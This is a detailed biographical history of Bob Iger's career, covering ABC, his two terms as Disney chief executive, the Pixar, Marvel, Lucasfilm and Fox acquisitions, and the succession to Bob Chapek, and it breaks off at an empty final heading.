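# Bob Iger's career: from ABC to two terms as chief executive of Disney

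## From local television to chief executive of Disney, 1972 to 2005

Bob Iger (born 1951) is an American media executive who was twice chief executive of the Walt Disney Company, from October 2005 to February 2020 and from November 2022 to March 2026. Disney's biography of him gives these dates and lists his present roles as senior adviser and board member. Apart from a few months in local television, he made his career at ABC and the companies that bought it. The ABC network hired him in 1974, Capital Cities bought ABC in the mid-1980s, and Disney bought the combined Capital Cities/ABC a decade later.

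In 1974 the American Broadcasting Company (ABC) was one of three big commercial television networks in the United States. A network makes or buys programmes, supplies them to local stations and sells the advertising. Disney began in 1923 as a cartoon studio and expanded into films and theme parks. At both companies, as is usual in the United States, shareholders elected a board of directors, which appointed the chief executive (CEO) to run the company and could dismiss him. A president and chief operating officer (COO), the second in command, managed daily operations. The chairman led the board. In many American companies the chairman is also the chief executive, and so leads the board that is meant to judge his work. Disney had this arrangement until 2004, and its collapse opened the way for Iger to become chief executive.

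### The weather, the studio floor and ABC Sports

Iger studied television and radio at Ithaca College in upstate New York and hosted a student television show there in 1972. According to Ithaca College's *Bob Iger, CEO, The Walt Disney Company*, he arrived wanting to be a sportscaster, found that other students were better at it, and discovered a talent for producing. After graduating in 1973, he presented the weather for about five months at a local station in Ithaca.

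Retellings often get details of Iger's early weather job wrong. Business Insider placed it at an ABC station in Ithaca, which wrongly implies that he started at the network. He joined ABC only in 1974, in another city and behind the cameras. *Wait, Is That Disney's Bob Iger Sharing the Weekly Weather* (2021), an article on the fan site AllEars that relies on the New York Times, says he held the weather job for a year at a cable station.

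ABC paid Iger, then 23, $150 a week as a studio supervisor in New York, according to Good Morning America's *Disney CEO Bob Iger talks career highlights, retirement ahead of memoir release*. His work included errands such as buying mouthwash for Frank Sinatra, a story from his memoir that CFI.co's *Book Review* (2020) retells. In 1976 he moved to ABC Sports, where he stayed for twelve years. Carmody's *ABC Chooses New President/CEO* (Washington Post, 1994) reports that by the age of 30 he was negotiating multi-million-dollar contracts with the National Football League. In 1987 he took charge of all scheduling and programme buying for the sports division.

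### Capital Cities and the thaw at Calgary

By then ABC had new owners. Capital Cities Communications, a medium-size New York company, had arranged to take over the much larger ABC for $3.5 billion (Sherman, 1985). Iger's prospects now depended on the two men who ran Capital Cities, neither of whom had any particular reason to know who he was. Thomas Murphy was chief executive until 1990, and Daniel Burke handled daily operations with "a mind-numbing attention to detail" (Television Academy, 2017).

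In February 1988, ABC broadcast the Winter Olympics from Calgary. Temperatures rose to around 60 degrees Fahrenheit (about 16 °C), the snow melted and the organisers could not hold the skiing. Iger, who was in charge of the programming, had to rebuild evenings of prime-time television at short notice, with the advertising already sold. His team filled the gaps with stories about people, especially the Jamaican bobsled team and Eddie "the Eagle" Edwards, a British ski jumper who was very popular despite having little skill. The ratings set a record for ABC.

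Burke was in Calgary, watching him work. Murphy recalled in Next TV's *Robert A. Iger* that Burke came back impressed by how calm Iger had been and said he was somebody to watch. The core of the story seems sound, because Carmody gave the same explanation in 1994, when Iger was an ABC executive whom few people outside television had heard of. Murphy told it after Iger had become famous, and such stories are often embellished over time. By the summer of 1988, Iger was executive vice president of the whole network group.

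A year later Murphy and Burke made him president of ABC Entertainment in Los Angeles, the division that chooses comedies and dramas. It was a bold appointment, since he had scheduled almost nothing but sport. His record there was mixed. *America's Funniest Home Videos*, made from clips that viewers sent in, was cheap and became a lasting hit. *Twin Peaks*, a surreal murder mystery that the film director David Lynch pitched to him at a restaurant, was a gamble. Ted Harbert, then a programming executive at ABC, told Next TV that Iger had championed it. He was also quick to drop it. *Iger, Bob*, an encyclopedia entry by Petruso, includes it among several dramas with devoted audiences that he cancelled when their ratings fell. *Cop Rock*, a police drama whose characters broke into song, failed after eleven episodes. Still, Petruso credits Iger with a part in ABC's rise to second among the networks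 in 1993–94 and first in 1994–95.

By 1993, after further promotions, he was president of the ABC Television Network Group, overseeing entertainment, news and sports. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that he was mentioned most often as a future head of Capital Cities/ABC. One analyst in the article thought the available candidates were too young or too narrow in their experience.

The board chose Iger, then 43, as president and chief operating officer of the parent company in September 1994. Some accounts give 1995, but Carmody's report of the decision appeared on 24 September 1994 and dates it to the Tuesday of that week. The report's headline wrongly gives his title as "President/CEO"; Murphy was still chief executive. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Company Town Annex* called Iger the leading inside candidate to succeed Murphy, who was likely to retire within a couple of years.

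### Disney buys the company

Murphy instead sold Capital Cities/ABC to Disney. On 13 July 1995 Michael Eisner, Disney's chairman and chief executive, ran into the investor Warren Buffett, Capital Cities/ABC's largest shareholder, at a media conference in Sun Valley, Idaho. Eisner asked whether the company was for sale, and Buffett took him down the road to see Murphy. Eisner told the Los Angeles Times (*Chemistry Made Talks Quick, Quiet*, 1995) that Disney had already tried to buy ABC in the mid-1980s, about three years before Sun Valley, and in early 1995. The day before he met Buffett, his executives had discussed a list of five possible purchases, with Capital Cities/ABC at the top.

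Murphy and Eisner negotiated over how much of the price Disney would pay in cash and how much in shares. Murphy made a final offer of $65 in cash and one Disney share for each Capital Cities share, and Eisner accepted. The companies announced the deal on 31 July 1995 and completed it on 9 February 1996. Disney's *Form 8-K* (1996), a filing with the stock-market regulator, gives the exact terms. Shareholders could take the standard mixture, or ask for $127 in cash or 2.048 Disney shares, within limits on the total of each. Disney's shares were at $62 just before completion, which made the three choices worth almost the same. Disney calculated its total cost as $19.03 billion, based on its share price of $57 at the time of the announcement. That was about $16.4 billion more than the value of Capital Cities' net tangible assets, so Disney was paying mostly for things like audiences, brand names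 and broadcasting licences. The Justice Department (1996) cleared the purchase after Disney agreed to sell one of the two Los Angeles stations it would otherwise have owned.

Disney bought Capital Cities/ABC mainly to gain an outlet for its films and programmes. Capital Cities/ABC owned a national network, controlled the sports channel ESPN and held stakes in other cable channels. In Reuters' *Disney Takes Over Capital Cities/ABC as Westinghouse Bids for CBS* (1995), Eisner spoke of "synergy" between the two companies, meaning that each could use and promote what the other had. The timing also helped, because Disney had little debt, interest rates were low and neither company had a division in trouble.

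The sale was a mixed blessing for Iger, who had been next in line to run a large public company that would now become a division of another. In public he was enthusiastic, and D23's *Bob Iger*, from Disney's official fan club, quotes him as "very excited to be a part of this new venture". Two weeks after the announcement, Eisner filled the vacant presidency of Disney with Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood agent. Associated Press' *Ovitz Named Disney President* described Ovitz as the heir apparent. Iger stayed to run ABC and was now two steps from the top of a bigger company.

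Ovitz lasted sixteen months, and Eisner then left the post empty, which gave Iger a chance to move up. In February 1999 Disney made Iger chairman of the ABC Group and president of Walt Disney International, with the task of bringing together the company's scattered foreign businesses. Steve Bornstein of ESPN took over the daily running of ABC, where prime-time ratings were flagging, according to Next TV's *ESPNs Bornstein Will Head ABC*. Disney called Iger's change a promotion, though it could as easily have been a polite way of moving him aside. Eleven months later, on 24 January 2000, he became president and chief operating officer of Disney and joined its board.

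The job made him answerable for ABC's next slump. The network relied on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, running it almost daily, and had little to replace it when its popularity faded. By 2002 ABC was last among the main networks and losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Petruso quotes Iger admitting to Fortune that he had let himself be "sucked into the vortex" of panic over the ratings. ABC recovered in 2004 with *Desperate Housewives* and *Lost*, and newspapers credited Iger when he became chief executive, though he deserved less credit than they suggested. He reportedly doubted *Lost*, and Petruso holds him responsible for firing Lloyd Braun and Susan Lyne, the two programming executives who had pushed for the new shows.

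### The revolt against Eisner

Disney's 2005 handover was the first of three planned ones in Iger's career, and the only one in which he was an applicant. It began as a fight over Eisner, who had run the company since 1984. Roy E. Disney, Walt's nephew, and his business partner Stanley Gold were directors and critics of Eisner. Late in 2003 they learned that a retirement rule would force Roy Disney off the board. Both resigned and began a public campaign for Eisner's removal.

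They pressed their case through the annual vote on directors. No rival candidates stood in 2004, so discontented shareholders could only withhold their votes, which had no direct effect on who won but counted as a public rebuke. Orwall, Steinberg and Lublin reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Eisner Steps Down as Disney Chairman* that shareholders were unhappy with Eisner's leadership, the board's governance and a share price that had lagged for most of seven years. Roy Disney's own complaint was about creativity. "Branding is something you do to cows," he told some 3,000 shareholders in Philadelphia on 3 March 2004.

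The company announced at the meeting that shareholders had withheld about 43% of the votes from Eisner. Next TV's *43% of Disney Voters Don't Endorse Eisner* gave the preliminary count as roughly 772 million votes withheld and 1,008 million in his favour. The later figure, 45.37%, appears in the Delaware judge William Chandler's opinion in *Shamrock Holdings of California, Inc. v. Iger* (Chandler, 2005). Roy Disney and Gold preferred a figure of 54.4%, which excluded the votes that brokers automatically cast for management when their clients send no instructions.

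On the evening of the meeting, the board took the chairmanship from Eisner and gave it to George Mitchell, a former US senator who was already a director. Eisner remained chief executive. According to Orwall and his co-writers, this was because Comcast, a cable company, was trying to buy Disney against the board's wishes, and directors were afraid to lose their chief executive during the takeover attempt. Shareholders had withheld about 24% of their votes from Mitchell, and many saw him as Eisner's ally.

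### How Iger got the job

On 9 September 2004 Eisner announced that he would retire when his contract ended two years later. Within days, Roy Disney and Gold wrote to the outside directors, accusing Eisner of stage-managing the appointment of an "anointed successor" and threatening to run their own candidates for the board. The directors responded by publicly promising to hire a search firm, consider outsiders as well as Iger, "the one internal candidate", and finish the search by June 2005. Roy Disney and Gold let the December deadline for nominating candidates pass because of that promise.

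Iger had been Eisner's deputy for almost five years, so he could neither defend the old management nor attack it with much credibility. In an excerpt from his 2019 memoir, *The Ride of a Lifetime*, published by Good Morning America, Iger says that Scott Miller, a political consultant, brought a ten-page plan to his office and told him to treat the selection as an election. Miller advised him to identify the directors who were swing voters and talk to them only about the future. "You cannot win this as an incumbent," Miller said. Miller also cut Iger's long list of plans down to three.

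Iger promised the board that Disney would put most of its time and money into high-quality work under strong brands, use new technology to make and deliver that work, and become properly international, particularly in China and India. The first promise was an answer of sorts to Roy Disney's joke about cows, though by "brand" Iger meant almost the opposite of what Roy Disney had mocked. He thought a trusted name became more valuable as the supply of entertainment grew, provided the work was good.

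Iger writes in the memoir that most of the ten directors he had to convince had "little or no faith" in him. The Los Angeles Times (2019) highlighted another passage, in which Eisner tells directors at a dinner that Iger would never succeed him. Documents from the time only partly support Iger's account of himself as an underdog. In September 2004 the board publicly called him "highly qualified" for the post, and according to TVWeek, Eisner had been backing him publicly since that month. The directors may still have doubted him privately, but Iger had advantages that are easy to overlook in the memoir's account of an uphill campaign.

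The board unanimously chose Iger on Saturday 12 March 2005 and announced its decision the next day. The release from Disney (2005) makes his appointment effective on 30 September, while Mitchell (2005), in *Statement made by Senator George J. Mitchell*, gave 1 October. The difference is trivial, since Eisner left on the last day of the financial year and Iger started on the first day of the next. Eisner left a year earlier than he had planned.

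Mitchell defended the search, saying the board had held eleven meetings on it, nine in person. Iger had attended none of them, and Eisner had attended only the opening part of the regular sessions. The directors had considered one internal candidate and several external ones. Mitchell also cited earnings growth of more than 60% in the last financial year. Associated Press' *Iger to replace Eisner as CEO* quotes him telling reporters that with numbers like those, "you don't encourage major change".

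Roy Disney and Gold answered that the board had found no outsider who wanted the job and had "handed Bob Iger the job by default". Their criticism of the field had some basis. Mitchell would not name the outside candidates, and the only one confirmed to have been interviewed was Meg Whitman, chief executive of the online marketplace eBay, who withdrew two days before the announcement. The directors knew Iger well after his five years on the board and, as far as the public could tell, had hardly anyone to compare him with.

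### The lawsuit and the peace

On 9 May 2005 the two men sued Iger, Eisner, Mitchell and five other directors in Delaware, where Disney is incorporated. They argued that the promise of an open search had been false and had tricked them into not running their own candidates, and they asked the court to void the last board election. On 6 June Chandler refused to dismiss the case. This was a limited victory, because at such an early stage a judge has to assume that the complaint is true and decide only whether it would then justify a remedy.

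He was unimpressed by most of the seven "troubling facts" in the complaint. He thought Mitchell's silence about the number of candidates proved nothing, and neither did the claim that Eisner and Iger had spent company money promoting Iger. But he found that three allegations together "(barely)" allowed the inference that the board had misled shareholders on purpose. These were that the board had interviewed only one outsider, that Mitchell had told her she was not a serious candidate, and that Eisner's presence at interviews was meant to deter outsiders. Mitchell had already denied the allegation about Eisner, but conceded that Eisner had sat in on part of one meeting with a candidate. He also said Eisner had sat in on no meeting with Iger, so that candidate must have been an outsider.

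The two sides settled on 8 July, a month before the trial date. Roy Disney became director emeritus, an honorary title without a vote, and received a consulting contract and an office on the studio lot. He and Gold dropped their lawsuits and agreed to run no rival candidates for five years, according to the joint statement reproduced in Animated Views' *Roy Disney and Walt Disney Co. Resolve Differences* (2005). Los Angeles Times' *Feud at Disney Ends Quietly* (2005) cited a source who said the directors expected to win in court but dreaded the publicity, having just been through a trial over Ovitz's large severance payment. Another source said Roy Disney was tired of the fight and wanted some tie to the company.

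Iger had spoken to both men several times to bring this about, according to both his memoir and the newspapers. He writes that Eisner "wasn't happy" about the olive branch but accepted that peace with Roy Disney was important. Critics had dismissed Iger as Eisner's understudy, but he was settling Eisner's quarrels before he took over. In late March, less than two weeks after Iger was named as successor, he and Eisner had announced the break-up of the central strategic planning department, which many executives felt Eisner used to control everything they did. By July Iger was trying to win over Steve Jobs, whose animation studio Pixar had broken off talks with Disney under Eisner. Iger took office on 1 October 2005.

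## The purchases of Pixar, Marvel, Lucasfilm and 21st Century Fox

Iger began his first term by buying Pixar from Steve Jobs and its other shareholders. He later bought the comics company Marvel, the *Star Wars* producer Lucasfilm and most of the media group 21st Century Fox. The first three deals had much the same reasoning. Disney would pay once for a franchise, a set of popular characters and stories, then earn from it for decades in films, television, toys and theme parks. Each new film would also advertise the toys and rides. A studio without parks or television channels could not do this on the same scale, so its characters were worth more to Disney than to their owner. Disney could offer a good price and still hope to profit.

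Disney paid more than four times as much for 21st Century Fox as for Pixar, Marvel and Lucasfilm combined, and Iger wanted it largely to compete with Netflix.

### Pixar, 2006

Disney had been releasing Pixar's films since *Toy Story* in 1995. When Iger took over, Pixar had one film left to deliver under their agreement, *Cars*, and Jobs had broken off talks about a new agreement during his feud with Eisner. Disney's own animators had not had a comparable success for years. In his memoir, Iger recalls watching the parade at the opening of Hong Kong Disneyland in September 2005 and noticing that almost all the characters from recent films were Pixar's.

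He approached Jobs first through Jobs's other company, Apple. In October 2005 Disney agreed to sell ABC programmes through Apple's iTunes store for viewing on the new video iPod. When Iger then suggested buying Pixar, the two men listed the arguments for and against on a whiteboard, according to the memoir. One of the main objections was that Disney's culture would destroy Pixar's.

They returned to that worry when they announced the deal. Jobs told investors that he and Iger had spent most of their time discussing how to preserve Pixar's culture, and much less discussing money (call transcript, Disney, 2006). Iger told the analysts that he had twice worked for companies that were taken over and knew what a takeover could do to morale. Jobs had other offers. Pixar could have made its films independently and hired another studio only to distribute them, as Lucasfilm did. He preferred Disney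 because a distribution agreement would still leave two companies with separate shareholders and conflicting aims, and because he had come to trust Iger. Jobs owned about half of Pixar and did not have to sell, which gives his explanation some weight even though people tend to say such things on the day of a merger.

On 24 January 2006, Disney announced that it would buy Pixar entirely with stock, giving 2.3 Disney shares for each Pixar share (Disney, 2006). At the closing price Disney used, $25.52, this valued each Pixar share at about $58.70 and the whole company at $7.4 billion, about a seventh of Disney's market value. Disney would also acquire Pixar's cash of just over $1 billion, so the net price was $6.3 billion.

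TVWeek's *Disney to Acquire Pixar* (2006) valued the offer at $59.78 per Pixar share, based on Disney's share price the next day. This was slightly above Pixar's market price of $57.57, but investors had been expecting the deal, so the market price may already have included some of the premium. The ratio of 2.3 Disney shares per Pixar share was fixed, so the offer's value would rise and fall with Disney's share price until the deal closed on 5 May 2006.

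Disney paid for Pixar in shares, but the finance chief, Tom Staggs, told investors that it intended to spend cash buying back as many shares as it issued, probably by the end of the 2007 financial year. He expected the acquisition to reduce earnings per share at first and to add to them by 2008.

Jobs joined Disney's board and became its largest individual shareholder. Pixar kept its name, its premises and its way of working. Its president, Ed Catmull, took charge of both Pixar and Disney's own animation studio. John Lasseter, its creative head, took charge of creative work at both studios and reported directly to Iger. Iger also wanted the makers of the original films to make any sequels, which Disney might otherwise have produced without them.

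Pixar continued to produce hits, and Disney's own animation studio recovered under Catmull and Lasseter, most visibly with *Frozen* in 2013. Iger had told investors that animation created more value at Disney than anything else the company made, so the old studio's recovery was probably as important to him as Pixar's films.

### Marvel, 2009

Disney was popular with young children and girls, but less so with boys. Marvel owned more than 5,000 characters, including Iron Man, Captain America and Thor, and had recently begun producing its own films. Its chief executive, Isaac Perlmutter, was a private and very frugal businessman who had rescued the company from bankruptcy. Iger's treatment of Pixar helped his case with Perlmutter. According to Iger's memoir, Jobs telephoned Perlmutter to vouch for Iger, and Perlmutter later said the call had made a difference.

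On 31 August 2009, Disney (2009) announced that it would pay $30 in cash and about 0.745 of a Disney share for each Marvel share. The offer was worth $50 a share, or roughly $4 billion in total. Perlmutter would continue to oversee Marvel and would work with Disney's other divisions on using Marvel's characters.

Before Disney bought Marvel, Marvel had licensed the film rights to some of its best characters to other studios: Sony had Spider-Man, and Fox had the X-Men and the Fantastic Four. *Disney Buys Lucasfilm* (Eric, 2012), a summary of a later investor call on the fan site TheForce.net, reports that Marvel came with far more restrictions on the use of characters than Lucasfilm did. Even so, *The Avengers* took more than $1.5 billion at the box office in 2012, and the films built around lesser-known heroes became the most successful series in cinema.

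Iger got along less well with Perlmutter, who clashed with Kevin Feige, the head of Marvel's film studio. In 2015 Iger transferred control of the studio from Perlmutter to Alan Horn, the head of Disney's film business. Perlmutter kept the comics and some other operations until Disney dismissed him during cost cuts in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that a year later he was supporting the investor Nelson Peltz's campaign for seats on Disney's board.

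### Lucasfilm, 2012

George Lucas owned all of Lucasfilm, so Iger had only one shareholder to persuade. The two men knew each other because Disney had run *Star Wars* attractions in its parks for years. Lucas also knew Pixar well, because it had begun as a computer department at Lucasfilm. He was approaching retirement and wanted *Star Wars* to continue without him. Disney could promise that, and it had let Pixar run itself after buying it.

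In October 2012 Disney and George Lucas agreed on a price of $4.05 billion for Lucasfilm, about half in cash and half in shares. According to Disney (2012), when the sale closed on 21 December, Lucas received $2.208 billion in cash and 37,076,679 shares worth $50 each, for a total of about $4.06 billion.

Disney's announcement (2012) explains unusually openly how the company valued Lucasfilm, a valuation that rested almost entirely on *Star Wars*. The chief financial officer, Jay Rasulo, estimated that the three most recent films would have averaged about $1.5 billion at the box office at 2012 prices. In 2005, a very good year and the last with a new film in the series, Lucasfilm made an operating profit of $550 million. The price was a little over seven times that profit. Rasulo also expected to sell more merchandise abroad and more products other than toys. Disney planned to release one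 film every two or three years, beginning in 2015.

Lucas chose the producer Kathleen Kennedy as his successor, but she would now report to Horn. Lucas himself became a "creative consultant", with no power to make decisions. Ain't It Cool News (2012), a film fan site, reported from the investor call that a detailed treatment for the next three films already existed. Disney had bought Lucas's outlines with the company but, according to Iger's memoir, had refused to promise to use them. Lucas still took the purchase as an unspoken promise. He felt betrayed when he learned at a meeting that the film-makers were going in another direction, and he complained that the finished film, *The Force Awakens*, contained nothing new. Iger concedes in the memoir that he could have handled this better. A week after the announcement, he had promised to protect *Star Wars* (Vella and Reingold, *Iger*, 2012).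 He and Lucas evidently disagreed about what protecting it involved.

*The Force Awakens* was a huge success in 2015. Disney then abandoned its cautious timetable and, counting that one, released five *Star Wars* films in four years. The fourth, *Solo*, did badly in 2018, and Iger said that year that he had released too much, too fast. Lucas still stayed on good terms with him, and *Fortune* listed him among Iger's allies against Peltz in 2024.

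### 21st Century Fox, 2017 to 2019

Disney earned much of its money from television channels, which collected fees from cable companies and sold advertising. Netflix had drawn viewers away from cable, but it also paid Disney to show its films. Iger decided that Disney should sell video directly to viewers. Disney already owned a third of BAMTech, a streaming technology company that had grown out of Major League Baseball, and in 2017 it paid $1.6 billion for a further 42%. That August it announced that it would launch a Disney service in 2019 and stop supplying new films to Netflix. On Disney's *Q4 FY19 Earnings Conference Call* (2019), Iger said the process had started with the BAMTech purchase.

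Disney decided to launch what became Disney+ before the Fox deal, which offered a way to do it on a larger scale. Rupert Murdoch, who controlled Fox, was willing to sell its film and television studios, most of its entertainment channels and its foreign businesses. He would keep Fox News, the Fox broadcasting network and the national sports channels in a separate company. Reuters' *It's Official* (2017) described the purchase as a search for greater scale against Netflix and Amazon. The deal also appealed to Iger because it would return the X-Men and the Fantastic Four to Marvel.

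Disney (2017) announced its first agreement with Fox, an all-stock deal, on 14 December. Fox's shareholders would receive 0.2745 of a Disney share for each of theirs, worth $52.4 billion in total, and would own about a quarter of Disney. Disney would also take on $13.7 billion of net debt. At the request of both Fox and Disney's board, Iger agreed to stay as chief executive until the end of 2021, which postponed his succession again.

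Comcast, which had made an unwelcome bid for Disney in 2004, offered $65 billion for the Fox businesses on 13 June 2018. Sperling (2018) reported in *Disney Plays Hardball With Comcast and Increases Its Bid for Fox* that Disney raised its own bid a week later, from $28 a share to $38. Disney (2018) valued the revised offer at $71.3 billion, or $85.1 billion including debt, with about half the payment now in cash. This time Disney protected the sellers against swings in its share price. If its shares were between $93.53 and $114.32 at completion, it would adjust the number it issued so that each Fox share still brought $38. Comcast withdrew its bid in July.

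Disney also had to satisfy the competition authorities. Disney and Fox both sold sports channels to cable distributors, and the Justice Department argued in *The Walt Disney Company Required to Divest Twenty-Two Regional Sports Networks* that a merger would raise the prices distributors paid. Disney agreed to sell the 22 regional networks, which showed local teams' games, and received about $11 billion for them in August 2019. The Justice Department approved the sale of 21 of them to Sinclair, a broadcasting company. Disney also gave up some European channels and agreed to sell Fox's sports business in Mexico.

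The purchase of 21st Century Fox closed on 20 March 2019. Disney's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) gives the final price as $69.5 billion, made up of $35.7 billion in cash and 307 million new shares. Disney's total borrowings rose from $20.9 billion to $47.0 billion in a year. The deal doubled Disney's stake in the streaming service Hulu to 60%, and an agreement in May with the other main owner gave Disney full operational control.

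Disney+ launched on 12 November 2019. By early October 2020 it had more than 73 million paying subscribers, which Disney (2020) called far above its expectations. The pandemic had kept people at home for much of that time, and the service was still losing money.

### What the franchise deals earned

Enthusiasts for Iger's deals often compare the price of a company with the box-office takings of its films, though takings above the price do not prove a profit. By 2014, for instance, the Marvel films had taken more than the $4 billion that Disney paid for Marvel, but cinemas keep a large part of each ticket, often about half, and Disney has to pay for making and advertising the films out of the rest. In the summer of 2019, Disney (2019) celebrated $8 billion in worldwide ticket sales since January, while its annual report shows cinema revenue of just $4.7 billion for the financial year to September.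 The two periods overlap only in part, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much of the takings never reaches the studio.

Money earned later is also worth less than money spent now. If Disney could have earned 8% a year elsewhere, the $4 billion it spent on Marvel in 2009 would have grown to about $8.6 billion by 2019, and the purchase had to do at least as well. However, box-office figures can make a deal look better or worse than it was, because they leave out toys, television, home viewing and theme parks, which were the main reason for buying franchises.

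According to Fortune (2024), Disney defended its purchases of Pixar, Marvel and Lucasfilm in a 70-page presentation to shareholders in March 2024, during the contest with Peltz. The three had cost nearly $15.5 billion in total, and Disney claimed returns on that money. Disney's accounts report results by division and never by franchise, so the disclosure was rare and is hard for outsiders to check. When a family visits a *Star Wars* area in a Disney park, for example, Disney has to decide how much of the profit to credit to Lucasfilm and how much to the hotel, the other rides and the Disney name, and it made those choices for the presentation while it was asking shareholders for their votes.

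Marvel has very likely earned back its purchase price several times over, given how many successful films and products followed. Pixar's return is harder to isolate, because Disney already earned money from distributing its films and might have continued to do so without buying the company. But Disney would not have gained Catmull and Lasseter to repair its own studio through a distribution agreement. Lucasfilm probably earned back its price too, although it produced fewer films and relied on one franchise.

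### Whether Disney overpaid for Fox

Peltz made a serious case that Disney had paid too much for Fox. The price rose by 36% in six months for the same businesses. Disney said they had become more valuable, mainly because of tax reform and better operating results. The cut in American corporate tax at the end of 2017 did raise the value of future profits, but Disney raised its offer by $19 billion within a week of Comcast's bid.

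Disney's net spending on Fox was lower than the headline price. Fox came with $25.7 billion in cash and $21.7 billion in borrowings. After accounting for both, and for the sale of the sports networks, the net cost was about $54.5 billion, though the true figure is somewhat higher because part of the cash had to cover taxes from the break-up of Fox. This was still more than three times what Disney had paid for Pixar, Marvel and Lucasfilm combined.

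From March to September 2019, the Fox businesses lost $1.03 billion and Hulu lost another $774 million, though these figures include large accounting charges from the purchase. The next year, Disney (2020) wrote down $5.0 billion of goodwill and other intangible assets, partly because the pandemic had damaged its international channels, many of which had come from Fox. Some of Fox's value had been in cable and satellite television, which Iger was trying to depend on less.

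Iger defended the purchase of Fox on strategic grounds. In June 2018 he said that it would bring "significant financial value" to the shareholders of both companies, and that six months of planning had made him more confident. To sell subscriptions worldwide, Disney needed more programmes, and Fox supplied *The Simpsons*, *Avatar*, National Geographic and studios that could make more. Disney also risked letting Comcast acquire these assets if it did not buy them itself.

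The success of Disney+ supports this argument less than it may appear to. Disney had planned the service before it agreed to buy Fox, and in 2018 it was promoting the service with Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* films. Most of the service's appeal came from the earlier, cheaper acquisitions. Fox mattered more to Hulu, and Disney might have bought a larger share of Hulu for far less. On the evidence, Iger had good reasons to want Fox at the first price, but the case for buying it was much weaker at the second.

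### The rise in market value

Disney's market value rose from $56 billion to $231 billion during Iger's first term, an increase of about 10% a year. Several things besides the acquisitions contributed to this growth, though admirers usually credit the acquisitions.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, grew to about two and a half times its starting level over the same period, and Disney would have been worth about $140 billion if it had merely matched that growth. The 307 million shares issued for Fox added $33.8 billion to Disney's value, at the price used in its accounts, without making existing shareholders richer. Disney also spent tens of billions of dollars buying back its own shares, which reduced their number, so the price of each share rose faster than the company's total value.

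Disney also had large businesses that Iger had not bought. In the 2019 financial year, the film studio had revenue of $11.1 billion, compared with $24.8 billion for the television networks and $26.2 billion for parks and consumer products. ESPN and the older parks would have earned a great deal under almost any chief executive, although Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* helped attract visitors to the parks and sell merchandise.

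How well Disney's shares did under Iger also depends on the dates chosen. His first term ended in February 2020, just before the pandemic closed the parks and cinemas. Peltz's investment firm, Trian (2024), measured the decade to 2024 and found that Disney's shares had done significantly worse than the S&P 500. That decade included most of the second half of Iger's first term, the Fox purchase, the pandemic and Bob Chapek's nearly three years as chief executive.

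## The handover to Bob Chapek and Iger's return, 2015 to 2022

Iger used to say that he would never run Disney for more than ten years, which would have meant leaving by October 2015. That February, Disney made Thomas Staggs chief operating officer, and most people expected him to be the next chief executive. Staggs had been finance chief during the Pixar purchase and had since run the theme parks. *The Palace Coup at the Magic Kingdom*, a New York Times investigation (Stewart and Barnes, 2024), reports that Iger soured on Staggs because Shanghai Disneyland, his project, was late and over budget. Disney announced Staggs's departure in April 2016, and he left in May.

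The Shanghai park also helped Bob Chapek's career. He had joined Disney in 1993 to work on video cassettes, and ran consumer products before taking over the parks in 2015. According to CNBC's *Disney's wildest ride* (2023), he and Iger travelled to Shanghai together more than ten times while Chapek brought construction costs under control.

Meanwhile Iger kept postponing his own retirement.

| Extension agreed | Old date for leaving as chief executive | New date |
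|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | March 2015 | June 2016 |
| October 2014 | June 2016 | June 2018 |
| March 2017 | June 2018 | July 2019 |
| December 2017 | July 2019 | December 2021 |

Together, the four extensions added almost seven years. CNBC counts only these because each came after Iger had said he planned to leave. Stewart and Barnes call the last one his sixth, which is also correct if one includes the ordinary renewals of 2008 and 2011. That extension was part of the Fox deal and came with stock awards worth up to $142 million.

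### How Iger chose Chapek

Iger first told Chapek in 2017 that he was a candidate for chief executive. Chapek was to meet the directors one by one, as Iger had done before his own appointment in 2005. The meetings were cancelled when the Fox deal delayed the succession, and they never took place.

In December 2019 Iger suggested to the board that they speed up the handover. Chapek would become chief executive, and Iger would be executive chairman until the end of 2021, directing Disney's creative work. Division heads would report to Chapek, who would report to Iger. Iger took the idea from Mark Parker, a Disney director who was handing over as chief executive of Nike and staying on as its executive chairman.

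Safra Catz, a director who ran the software company Oracle, asked why Chapek should not start as chief operating officer. Iger said he did not want to repeat what had happened to Staggs, whose colleagues thought he was only auditioning and went over his head to Iger. The directors put off the decision until after the holidays and agreed to the plan in late January.

The best-known alternatives to Chapek were Kevin Mayer, who ran streaming, and Peter Rice, who ran television entertainment. CNBC reports that directors thought both men were too brash. Mayer had also never run a large business, and Rice had arrived from Fox less than two years earlier. Iger preferred Chapek for his integrity and his record of cutting costs and raising profits.

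Nobody seems to have examined Chapek very closely. Iger did not consult anyone who worked directly for him, and the board did not interview Chapek for the job. Susan Arnold, the lead independent director, told Chapek over lunch that the board had chosen him. When the finance chief, Christine McCarthy, heard the news, she warned Iger that Chapek knew little about television or sports, had few contacts in Hollywood and had never dealt with Wall Street. "I think he can do it," Iger told her. "And I'll still be around." Iger had faced similar doubts when he moved from sports to ABC Entertainment in 1989.

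### Who reported to whom

The plan nearly collapsed on 24 February 2020, the day before the announcement. Disney's top lawyer, Alan Braverman, told Iger that the company's bylaws required the chief executive to report to the board. Iger would not give up control, so Braverman and the communications chief, Zenia Mucha, devised a compromise in which Chapek would report to both Iger and the board. Stewart and Barnes found that the directors had not discussed or voted on the compromise as a group, and that nobody told Chapek about it.

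Disney announced the change on 25 February, with immediate effect. Chapek did not get a seat on the board, and Iger stayed in the chief executive's office. Eisner had suggested a very similar arrangement in 2004, with himself as chairman and Iger as chief executive. Roy Disney and Gold attacked it, and Eisner had to leave completely, which left Iger free to buy Pixar within months of taking over.

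To explain the timing of the handover, Chapek suggests in his 2026 memoir that Iger secretly knew about Covid in 2019 and sent him to face it in his place. In a sceptical French review, *Behind the Castle Walls, Bob Chapek à l'attaque du château Disney*, Fournier (2026) wonders whether this is pure madness. The dates count against Chapek's theory. Iger was already proposing the handover at the December board meeting, using a model that Nike had announced in October, and China did not disclose the outbreak until 31 December.

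The pandemic may have influenced when Iger handed over the job. By mid-February Disney had closed its parks in Shanghai and Hong Kong, and ABC News had briefed Iger in detail on the virus. Mucha advised him to wait, but he refused. Disney and its directors deny that the pandemic affected the timing, but the only reason the directors could give Stewart and Barnes for the hurry was that Iger wanted it.

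### Where the story comes from

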